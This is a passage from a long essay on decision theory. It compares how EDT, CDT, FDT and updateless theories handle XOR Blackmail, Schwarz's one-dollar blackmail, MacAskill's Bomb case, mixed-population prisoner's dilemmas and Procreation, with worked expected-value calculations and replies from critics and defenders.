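The infestation contributes $10,000 to both totals. The policy of paying adds $990 because an agent who follows it receives the letter and pays $1,000 in the 99% of cases where there is no infestation. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the letter is about a company scandal that has a 0.4% chance of being real and would cost a trading program $150 million, and the sender demands $100 million. A program that pays loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

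The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose he is right about the agent 99% of the time and termites again have a prior probability of 1%. Among people who pay on receiving the letter, about one in 10,000 has termites, and among people who refuse, half do. Eve therefore expects to lose about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she still pays. Soares thinks the problem probably works even with a predictor who is right 51% of the time, if termites cost enough more than the payment the letter demands. With the same payment and prior probability, termites would have to cost about $1.26 million for Eve to pay.

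### What Eve gets wrong

Soares and Levinstein regard cases like this one as fatal to EDT. They prefer it to the smoking lesion as a counterexample because the tickle defence doesn't help here. Eells's student can already feel his inclination, so he learns nothing from acting on it. But even if Eve knows her inclinations perfectly, and knows that she is about to pay, it is still true that letter-holders who pay have no termites.

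This correlation exists only among people who received the letter. In the population as a whole, payers and refusers have termites equally often. The predictor creates the correlation by writing only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. Eve pays because she first updates on having the letter and then asks what her choice would indicate about termites.

An updateless EDT agent instead evaluates each policy from before any letter came. Learning that its policy was to pay would leave the chance of termites at 1%, the same as learning that its policy was to refuse. Its expected losses are therefore those in the table, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so it refuses. XOR Blackmail is thus evidence against EDT combined with updating, but it gives no reason to prefer FDT to updateless EDT. This fits the suggestion in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as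 commitment* that EDT works well once the agent acts on the commitments it would have made.

The same is true of a case that Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider even stronger evidence that EDT pays for good news. John's kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and with 10% probability if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the device show red in any later round, and the kidnappers then erase his memory. John knows that he will choose the same way each time. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the red light may be one he paid for, which is no evidence about the coin, so his estimate of the chance of torture falls. EDT therefore tells him to pay, though paying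 only makes the signal less reliable. This case doesn't need an uncannily accurate predictor, but it depends on disputed views about how to update after possible memory loss. An updateless EDT agent would keep the dollar, since the chance of torture is 50% under either policy.

Eve might also become less certain that a letter has really arrived. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) argues that if the predictor simulates her, she cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real recipient, and that this makes her reasoning more like an updateless agent's. How much this changes her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is the simulation.

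XOR Blackmail has little to do with threats. Yudkowsky objects to the name in *Termite dilemma*, a LessWrong reference page, because this is not what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there and will do nothing to an agent who refuses to pay. Carl and Fiona receive the letter only if they have termites, so for them it is a free and reliable warning, which the predictor might send to build up his credibility with people like Eve. The claim that FDT protects its followers against threats therefore has to rest on cases like Mechanical Blackmail.

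### A demand for one dollar

In Schwarz's objection to FDT, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He predicts people's responses extremely reliably but not infallibly, so he may threaten someone who will refuse. You are also certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT tells you to refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" and asks how FDT's reason could be relevant to someone who has already received a demand.

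If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, Fiona refuses only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. With a less accurate blackmailer, she pays the dollar, as Schwarz recommends. When the 2022 commenter accused him of overlooking this, Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, depending on the error rate. But he replied that his objection requires only one possible case in which the blackmailer is fallible but accurate enough for Fiona to refuse, and that such cases clearly exist.

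In *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, the LessWrong contributor Heighn argues that it is irrelevant how FDT agents fare when they receive a threat, because the blackmailer would know that they won't pay and so would not threaten them. This is true if the blackmailer is infallible, but Schwarz stipulates that he is not.

Heighn gives a better reply in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a later exchange with another contributor. In omnizoid's version of the problem, the blackmailer has only a one in a googol (10^100) chance of picking somebody who won't give in. Heighn points out that a near-certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one in a googol chance of losing $1,000,000. Heighn answers the objection that the demand has already arrived by arguing that the victim's decision first takes place in the blackmailer's head, when he predicts it, and that this decision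 determines how often people like her receive a demand at all.

Suppose ten million people could receive Schwarz's demand, and the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one in ten million of those who would refuse. If all would pay, each loses $1, for a total of $10 million. If all would refuse, he threatens one person, who loses $1,000,000, so the average loss is ten cents. Heighn is right that refusing is a much better policy for the group, and for any member who does not yet know whether she will be threatened. But Schwarz is asking about the person who has already been threatened. She can save $999,999 by paying, and her refusal can no longer save anyone else's money.

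In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid makes this point by saying that decision theory is not about what kind of agent to be. The post grants that some kinds of agent do better on average, but argues that someone already in the situation cares only about what she can get from the act.

Another defender of FDT, who writes as dxu, tries to give the victim herself a reason to refuse. According to dxu, the story does not specify whether the person reading the demand is the real victim or one the blackmailer imagines when making his prediction. If she would refuse, she is very probably the imagined one, and her refusal prevents the real threat. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. His reply seems right if the blackmailer only thinks about his victims, because someone reading the demand cannot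 be an imagined victim who has no experiences. The argument therefore needs a predictor who runs a conscious simulation.

### Pride and revenge

Schwarz thinks a sensible agent can follow CDT and still be hard to blackmail, provided he is proud enough that he would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than pay. In Schwarz's example, Stormy blackmails Donald over an indiscretion that she cannot reveal without being exposed herself.

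Suppose Carl dislikes giving in to a blackmailer as much as he would dislike losing *h* dollars. He then refuses whenever *d* + *h* is greater than *D*. To refuse in Mechanical Blackmail, he needs an *h* of more than $999,000. With an *h* of $50,000, he would refuse a demand for $1,000 if the threatened damage were less than $51,000, and pay if it were more. Fiona's decision also depends on how well the blackmailer predicts her. She refuses a perfect predictor however large the damage, but pays a fallible one if the damage is large enough. Carl pays either one if the damage exceeds *d* + *h*.

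Unlike pride, a taste for revenge gives Carl a reason to refuse only if refusing hurts the blackmailer, as it does when carrying out the threat exposes Stormy too or when the program publishes what incriminates them both. It doesn't help against someone who loses little by carrying out the threat. Neither motive would probably stop Eve from paying when she reads the termite letter. There is no blackmailer to hurt, and paying is such good news that she would refuse only if avoiding it were worth more than $999,000 to her.

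Heighn objects that Schwarz has replaced the problem instead of solving it, because the agent's preferences are part of the original description. Changing them is like claiming that a chess program can beat a champion because it redefines the opening position as a win. Heighn also complains that each case needs its own change to the preferences. Donald has to be proud or vengeful, and a prisoner who faces her twin has to care about the twin's sentence.

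This is a fair reply to anyone who says a purely selfish victim should refuse out of pride. But Schwarz says that such a victim should pay. He brings up pride when discussing how to design an agent that would succeed in a world like ours, and he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. In a comment on his later post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on treating utility as just money or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, reputation, and punishing those who make unfair offers. Such motives could explain why refusing a blackmailer seems admirable to people who have never heard of FDT.

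A CDT agent could also keep its selfish preferences and bind itself. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes one general commitment, made as early as possible, to act in every later situation in whatever way it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Someone who could do this would refuse the same blackmailers that Fiona does, as long as the blackmailers made their predictions after the commitment. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that ideally rational agents can bind themselves, but he would not call the refusal a rational decision, because he thinks people who have bound themselves no longer decide anything and merely carry out the plan.

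The designs' responses below assume a demand of $1,000, with $1,000,000 at stake, and a predictor error rate below 0.1%. "Strong pride" means an *h* above $999,000.

| Design | Predictor who threatens only expected payers | Blackmailer who threatens everyone | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| CDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| CDT with strong pride | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
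| Updateless EDT | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| FDT | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

Strong pride, updateless EDT and FDT all deter the accurate predictor, because she looks at how her victims decide before she threatens them. None of them deters a blackmailer who threatens everyone without looking. Against her, Fiona loses $1,000, while the proud agent loses $1,000,000 and, given what he wants, prefers that to paying. He may still do better than Fiona if the blackmailer threatens indiscriminately only while it is profitable, since she would stop if she faced a population of proud agents, but a population of Fionas would keep paying her.

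## The Bomb case: when following the policy means certain loss

In Schwarz's case of the one-dollar demand, refusing may appeal to people partly because they dislike giving in to a blackmailer. The Bomb case, which MacAskill sets out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, has no blackmailer. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

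A long-dead predictor decided what to put in Left by running a simulation of you. She put a bomb there if the simulation took Right, and nothing if it took Left. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) predictions. In a note, she told you that she had predicted you would take Right, so she put a bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, your life is happy, and you know that you will never meet another agent or face another choice that somebody has predicted.

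Carl (CDT) and Eve (EDT) can see the bomb, so they compare losing $100 with burning to death and take Right, whereas Fiona (FDT) takes Left.

### Why FDT takes Left

Fiona intervenes on the node for what her function outputs when it receives "bomb in Left" as input. If she sets it to "Right", the predictor foresees this and plants the bomb, and Fiona pays $100. If she sets it to "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresees that too and leaves the box empty, so Fiona pays nothing. She burns only if the predictor makes a mistake. Let *D* be the badness of burning to death, in dollars. The expected losses are then:

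Left: 10^−24 × *D*

Right: $100

Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than about $10^26, roughly a trillion times what the world produces in a year. *D* measures how she trades small risks of death against money, not the sum for which she would sell her life. If she would pay at most $100 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of burning to death, *D* is $10 million, and Left is the better policy against any predictor that errs less than once in 100,000 predictions. MacAskill's predictor errs far less often than that.

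If the note reports what you will do after reading it, you could do the opposite and prove it wrong. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) points out that a predictor who always left a truthful note could not keep her error rate against someone who did this. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a modified FDT, avoids the problem by having her predict how you would respond to the note and the bomb together. If you would take Right, she leaves both, and if you would take Left, she leaves neither. Fiona's calculation above assumes this version.

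The same post says Bomb then has the same structure as a ransomware attack. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if he expects the company to pay $100 to recover it. The post adds only the assumption that a refusal leaves him worse off, which gives him a reason not to target refusers. The condition for taking Left is the same as the condition for refusing a blackmailer who demands $100 and has a one in 10^24 chance of targeting a refuser. Someone who admires Fiona's refusal in Mechanical Blackmail but is appalled by her choice here needs to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

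### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks FDT violates a basic constraint on decision theories, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, if you know what state the world is in and how much utility each act would give you, you should choose the act with the most utility. In Bomb, you know that taking Left means burning to death and taking Right means losing $100, yet FDT recommends Left. MacAskill considers this much more implausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

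One might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that anything in your evidence has probability 1, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. The second answer is enough, because someone who is only 99.9% sure the bomb is real still has an overwhelming reason to avoid it once she updates.

Doubts about the predictor make more difference to Fiona. Suppose she assigns a prior probability *q* to the predictor being a fraud who plants a bomb for everyone. Taking Left has an expected loss of about *q* × *D*, while taking Right still costs $100. If *D* is $10 million, Fiona takes Right whenever *q* is above one in 100,000. A commenter on the 2025 post concludes that in realistic versions of the case, where the agent isn't sure of the set-up, the answer is almost always Right.

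But FDT looks worse when the doubt is smaller. If *q* is one in a billion, the expected loss from fraud is only one cent, so Fiona still takes Left. If a person who would take Left sees a bomb, though, fraud is a quadrillion times more likely than an honest mistake. An updateful agent with the same prior would be practically certain that the bomb was there regardless of what she would do. Fiona chooses by the prior, so she still takes Left and burns.

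Defenders reply that Guaranteed Payoffs rules out too much. The rescued hitchhiker also knows the state of the world and all the payoffs, so the principle requires her to keep her $1,000. Commenters on MacAskill's essay add that someone who followed it could not make credible promises, and that a country that followed it would never retaliate after a nuclear attack, so its threat to retaliate would deter nobody who understood this. Another commenter imagines a predictor who offers you a bet on a fair coin that wins you $2 or loses you $1. He pays your winnings only if he predicts that you would have paid had you lost. A policy of paying is worth 50 cents a toss on average, but once you have lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep your dollar. The predictor foresees this, so he would not have paid you the $2 had you won.

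These cases show that the principle isn't neutral, since it forbids the choices that make updateless theories distinctive. But they don't all support taking Left. The hitchhiker's policy has already saved her life, so arguably she owes the driver something, whereas the person looking at the bomb has gained nothing from her policy and is about to die because of it. This difference doesn't matter in FDT, which ranks policies only by how well they do in expectation under the prior.

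Another complaint is that the stakes distort our judgment. A commenter imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death, and expects most people would not press it. Yet an American who drives one mile accepts a risk of death roughly ten quadrillion times greater. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes FDT's advice less horrifying, but you would still know that taking Left costs $900 more than taking Right.

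### Judging a choice by the prior

Demski replies that UDT is optimal in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility by its own prior. If one draws Bomb as a single-player game tree, with the predictor's accuracy as a chance event, taking Left is the best strategy for the whole tree. Taking Right is optimal only if the strategy must also be best from the point where the bomb is visible, a requirement that subgame perfection imposes and UDT drops. Demski notes that this argument doesn't need counterpossibles.

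MacAskill doubts that the prior is the right standard. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice by your prior, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what you learn. If your prior gave avocado a 60% chance of being your favourite, always choosing avocado would get you your favourite 60% of the time, while choosing whichever you turned out to like would get it every time. UDT therefore recommends hummus too. This answer succeeds, but the sandwich case differs from Bomb because the sandwiches on offer don't depend on a prediction of how you would react to tasting hummus.

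Demski also says the prior should come from the problem's "construction", his term for a well-specified way of putting agents into it. He thinks nobody should state a decision problem without one. In Bomb the construction includes the predictor and her error rate, so people who take Left almost never see a bomb. If eight billion such people each faced the predictor once a second, it would take about four million years on average for the first of them to burn. With an infallible predictor, the construction could never put such a person in front of a bomb. If MacAskill had said only that Left kills you and Right costs $100, Fiona would take Right, but Demski regards that as a different problem. *Coherent Care* similarly argues that a decision problem is more than the point at which somebody decides, even if it contains only one such point.

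He compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then says the bet was irrational. Another commenter compares it to calling airline passengers morons because their plane crashed. But the gambler and the passengers had to choose before they knew the outcome. A passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash should not board it just because flying is usually safe.

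A defender can answer that the passenger's response to the warning has no effect on whether planes crash, whereas a person's response to a bomb affects how likely she is to find one. This difference makes taking Left the better policy, which MacAskill doesn't need to deny. Demski mainly aims to show that FDT's choice is optimal by a standard that makes sense even to people who reject it. He does show this, but he doesn't give the person facing the bomb a reason to care about a standard that includes outcomes she has already ruled out.

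### What the simulated agent saw

Dai pointed out in the same discussion that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. In that case, a real bomb means the predictor made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and her prediction did not depend on what you would do on seeing a bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, so UDT agrees with MacAskill.

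If the simulation saw a bomb, you may not be able to tell whether you are the simulation, as dxu argued about the one-dollar demand. The 2025 post uses this to deny that an FDT agent takes Left in the full knowledge that she will burn. It compares Bomb to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss, with the option of opening a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Opening the box is worth $4,950 on average, and you can't follow the advice "leave it closed if the coin landed tails" because you don't know how the coin landed. In Bomb, likewise, the simulation of someone who takes Left always sees a bomb, but the real person sees one in only 1 in 10^24 cases. If you are about to take Left, you are almost certainly the simulation, so your choice will save the real person $100.

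Like dxu's argument, this defence works only if the predictor runs a simulation. A commenter on the post supposes that she carefully analysed your brain instead. FDT apparently still recommends Left, because her analysis and your choice depend on the same function, but in that case you have no particular reason to think you might be a simulation.

Dai thinks the defence also fails for someone who is selfish in the ordinary way. Such a person can reason that if she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. So Right is better for her if she is real and no worse if she is not, however unlikely she is to be real.

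Her values are *indexical*, meaning that they depend on which person she is as well as on what happens in the world. UDT cannot represent such values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". A UDT agent therefore cares about its copies as it cares about itself. Dai thinks this is acceptable for an AI, since giving an AI selfish values doesn't seem to make sense, but humans plausibly have such values already.

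Another commenter replied that even this selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before she opened her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could reply that she had not in fact done so. He did not know how to answer her unless someone could show that her values were wrong. The commenter then suggested that she could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counted only people who had seen it without having committed themselves. She would then take Right. Dai replied that she would no longer be selfish in the original sense, and might hesitate to change her values in this way. Dai, who invented UDT, therefore accepts that on this reading of Bomb it gives an ordinarily selfish human the intuitively wrong answer.

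### Acts, agents and rules

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are evaluating different things. Acts, dispositions, rules and whole agents can all be assessed, and he calls these "evaluative focal points". He also separates the standard for success from the method for achieving it. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but plays better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which decision procedure would serve an agent best over its lifetime, and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. CDT and EDT assess acts directly, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival. Schwarz also thinks the main idea behind FDT is that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good it is for the agent.

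MacAskill's alternative is global CDT, which assesses acts, dispositions and everything else by their expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is right to become someone who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are. In Bomb, the best disposition to have had when the predictor examined you was to take Left, because it would have caused her to leave that box empty. Now that the bomb is there, the best act is to take Right, so someone with the best disposition will act wrongly. MacAskill sees no contradiction in this, because global CDT judges the disposition and the act separately.

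The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar position in a comment on a 2026 essay by Schmied. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act, contrary to what people expect. He compares this to the familiar conflict in debates about utilitarianism between judging acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs.

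Supporters of FDT reject this settlement. Demski thinks the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should select the best acts, so distinguishing the levels only clarifies the disagreement. He adds that global CDT can assess an algorithm's output for a given input, and that the best output for the input "bomb in Left" is "Left". Yudkowsky replies to Easwaran that FDT takes the algorithm as fixed and determines what it should output, rather than comparing algorithms.

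A global causalist can accept Demski's verdict about the output and still say that the act is wrong. But the person in front of the boxes has to choose one of them. Global CDT gives her a reason to take Right, because doing so will save her life, and the advantage of the better disposition depended on a prediction that has already been made. Global CDT therefore gives her the same advice as CDT, along with an explanation of why she might wish her disposition had been different.

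### A theory of commitment

In an essay published in July 2026, Schmied applies to Bomb the same general commitment that would let a CDT agent refuse blackmailers. He suggests presenting the updateless part of LessWrong's decision theory as "commitment theory" instead of as an account of rational choice. Under decision theory, taking Right would be the rational act in Bomb, but someone who had made the commitment would take Left out of loyalty to her past self, knowing that this was irrational.

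This would change little about what committed agents do. They would still pay the driver, refuse the accurate blackmailer and take Left. But FDT recommends Left to anyone who shares Fiona's prior, while commitment theory gives people no reason to take Left if they never made the commitment.

The timing of the commitment also matters, because the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If you first consider the commitment after her death, committing cannot empty the box, so by CDT's standards you should leave Bomb out of the commitment. Yudkowsky raises the general problem in his comment, saying that a CDT agent who makes the grand commitment becomes "Son-of-CDT", which differs from FDT and loses when agents race to commit first. Schmied replies that nobody has predicted uncommitted humans closely enough for this to matter. That is a reasonable claim about real life, but Bomb stipulates such a predictor.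 Another commenter argues that a commitment someone has reason to make now would be updateless only about what she learns later, so it would also exclude many counterfactual muggings.

People may not be able to commit themselves this firmly. One reader would give up a few hundred dollars or more to honour what his past self would have wanted, but says that if he has to burn to death, "my past self is on his own". An accurate predictor would foresee this and plant the bomb, and the reader would take Right and lose $100. Another reader finds it easy to take one box in Newcomb's problem but doubts that he could take Left, because he might be wrong about decision theory, and here the mistake would kill him rather than lose him $1,000.

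Reading the theory as one about commitment leaves open whether taking Left is correct for someone who never committed to it. One critic in the comments says the only philosophically interesting claim was that rationality requires this way of thinking, and that the rest is fairly trivial. *Pragmatic FDT* leaves the question open. It says that "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and that the word "rational" does not settle who is right. Schmied offers the commitment reading only as a starting point, and personally believes that taking Left is correct. His series *Decision theory and metaphysics* argues that the full view depends on metaphysical claims, and that these claims are true.

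## Mixed populations and rigged problems: who ends up with more?

Defenders of FDT accept the fatal choice in Bomb because the policy behind it has the best average result. Yudkowsky and Soares judge whole theories similarly, and they know of no fair problem in which followers of a rival theory gain more utility than followers of FDT. But an agent's results also depend on whom it meets, and in some populations a few followers of CDT do better than the updateless agents around them.

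### A few defectors among many cooperators

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai describes a population in which most members follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who the CDT agents are. They are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Dai says the CDT agents do better, but gives no figures. Suppose two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. Cooperating then always lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the partner's by 6.

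The CDT agents defect, since nothing they do affects their partners. The UDT agents all run the same function on the same information, so they all make the same choice. If they defect, everyone gets 4. If they cooperate and a share *c* of the population follows CDT, the average payoffs are:

UDT: (1 − *c*) × 7 + *c* × 1 = 7 − 6*c*

CDT: (1 − *c*) × 10 + *c* × 4 = 10 − 6*c*

The UDT agents cooperate as long as *c* is below one half, because 7 − 6*c* is then more than 4. If 10% of the population follows CDT, the UDT agents average 6.4 and the CDT agents average 9.4.

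A UDT agent cannot close this gap by defecting. If its function output "defect", the other UDT agents would defect too, and its payoff would fall from 6.4 to 4. Carl, who follows CDT, gets 9.4 because his partners' choices don't depend on his. The UDT agents are therefore making the best choice available to their function, but an engineer adding one more agent to this population should build a CDT agent. If successful agents multiplied faster, the share of CDT agents would grow until it reached one half. The UDT agents would then start defecting too, and everyone would get 4.

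Dai asks what this implies without answering. He lists it among several problems with UDT that, as far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved, and he is not sure that UDT is even on the right track. He thinks MIRI was too confident in presenting FDT as a clear advance. He suggests that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought makes decision theory more puzzling than anyone had realised.

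### When agents can recognise each other

The CDT agents lose their advantage if the others can usually identify them. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated a population of 10,000 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. A third followed FDT, a third always defected, as CDT agents would, and a third always cooperated. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. After every 100 rounds of random pairings, the program copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. It also changed the type of 0.1% at random.

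The FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified their partner as another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation, their average payoff was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators. The FDT agents did slightly worse than the defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes cooperated with those types by mistake. But they averaged 6.7 when they met each other, while a defector who met an FDT agent averaged only 4.3. Over the following generations, the FDT agents came to dominate the population.

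In Topper's other runs, FDT agents never cooperated when signals were right 60% of the time or less, so they did exactly as well as the defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually took over. They also took over when CDT agents began with a large majority, but only if agents sometimes changed type at random. Without those changes, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

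Topper concludes that in this setting FDT can do better than CDT but never worse. This conclusion depends on the simulated agents defecting whenever the signal wrongly identifies their partner as another type, even when everyone follows FDT and knows it. Topper acknowledges this peculiarity. Like the UDT1 agents who failed to coordinate, each agent chooses an output for the signal it received and takes its outputs for other signals as fixed. An all-FDT population therefore averages 6.7 instead of 7.

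Topper would prefer agents with the same beliefs to make the same choice, whichever signal led them to those beliefs. But this improvement would expose them to Dai's problem. Suppose the population contained only FDT and CDT agents and the signal carried no information. The improved FDT agents would ignore the signal and cooperate whenever they were in the majority, and the CDT agents would again average 3 more than the FDT agents. So FDT agents avoid exploitation here either because they can recognise defectors or because they fail to cooperate when it would benefit them.

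In a second simulation, agents faced Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT agents quickly took over the population, even when every agent started out following CDT. In a third simulation, each agent tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. The FDT agents' first guess, 21.05, was exactly right, while the CDT agents guessed 23.68. But Topper had programmed the CDT agents to leave other CDT agents out of their estimates, and concedes that this makes their reasoning rather shallow.

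Topper hoped that simulations could settle questions that philosophical argument had not. But a causal decision theorist can accept all these results, because they concern dispositions rather than single acts. Schwarz says in a comment on his blog that average success across a population is the wrong test of a decision theory. He would ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents by that test, though he admits that he can't prove it is the right one.

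### Two problems that CDT agents lose

In Death in Damascus, a man meets Death, who says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death had predicted the journey in his appointment book. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made the story well known among decision theorists in 1978. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts people perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000.

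Fiona, who follows FDT, expects to die wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. Carl cannot settle on a choice. Whichever city he expects to choose, he concludes that Death will be there and wants to choose the other. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that such an agent should adjust his beliefs until neither option looks better. Carl reaches this point when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay and that Death will come to Damascus. He then values either choice at $499,500, although he knows that he will die in whichever city he chooses.

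Now someone offers Carl a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so Carl would have a 50% chance of survival if he let the coin choose the city. But Carl calculates as if he already had about that chance, so he doesn't think the coin is worth a dollar. Fiona compares certain death with an even chance of living and buys the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares call Carl's refusal "wildly irrational". Soares and Levinstein, who named their paper after the problem, also count it as a case FDT gets right. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists do not agree that CDT goes wrong in cases like this. In their view, nothing the man does now can change where Death will be, and wherever that is, he would have survived by going to the other city.

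*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler problem, with an imperfect predictor and no life at stake. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy.

The seller left at most one box empty, so the probabilities Carl assigns to finding money in the two boxes add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. But whichever box he buys contains the $3 only a quarter of the time, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents. Carl agrees with this valuation once he has paid, because his purchase is then evidence about the prediction. Eve, who follows EDT, and Fiona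 both keep their dollar.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. Carl knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. A follower of EDT who knew that he would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay, because he too would expect to lose money on Tuesday's purchase.

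In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can say that Carl made the best of a situation where the million was already missing. This reply is less convincing when he can walk away without losing anything. The seller also has a reason to arrange the situation, whereas nobody profits by offering people Newcomb's boxes.

Carl's best defence is to be unpredictable. If he tossed a coin to choose a box and the seller had filled only one, he would gain 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that he would have to be completely unpredictable. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. Carl then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Most people are more predictable than they would like to be, and one online program that plays rock-paper-scissors has reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost. Standard CDT also gives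 Carl no reason to toss the coin, since he never expects it to do better than choosing the box he thinks is more likely to be full. If he tosses it anyway, the seller can watch for this and empty both boxes.

Neal suggests that it may be impossible to actually set up this offer, or other problems that supposedly count against CDT. That view seems hard to defend if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code. A defender of CDT would have to either say that such a program does not really follow the theory or accept the loss.

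### Procreation

Schwarz designed a problem in which FDT agents do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure having them would make him miserable, though he would still rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them.

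Suppose that not existing is worth 0, a miserable life is worth 60 and a happy life without children is worth 100. Let *q* be the probability that the man would not exist if FDT recommended against children. If he follows FDT, he values having children at 60 and not having them at (1 − *q*) × 100, so he has them whenever *q* is above 40%. If he follows CDT, he takes his existence for granted, has no children and gets 100.

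Several readers of Schwarz's blog have objected. One argues that the problem gives the two agents different options, since the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. Another says the story is impossible. The father's existence did not depend on his choice in the same way, so FDT would have recommended against having children. If his existence did depend on it, the same question would arise for the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no reason to procreate.

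Schwarz answers the second objection by pointing out that the man has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, but may be mistaken. This keeps the story possible, but makes FDT's advice depend on how likely he thinks it is that the two choices were linked. The first objection is a problem for defenders of FDT, because a causal decision theorist can say the same about Newcomb's problem, where Carl chooses between $1,000 and nothing while Fiona usually chooses between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. If different options make a comparison unfair in Procreation, they seem to make it unfair in Newcomb's problem too.

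Procreation also weakens the suggestion that FDT is the theory an engineer would choose for an agent. The father has already made his decision, so giving the son FDT instead of CDT only makes the son miserable. As in Dai's population, FDT counts benefits that come from other followers of the theory as results of the agent's choice, even though this agent would receive them if he followed a different theory.

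### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can rig a problem against any theory. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. Another could reward people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but this would be a poor argument for "alphabetical decision theory". So they limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds only to whether an agent will take one box, not to the agent's reasons.

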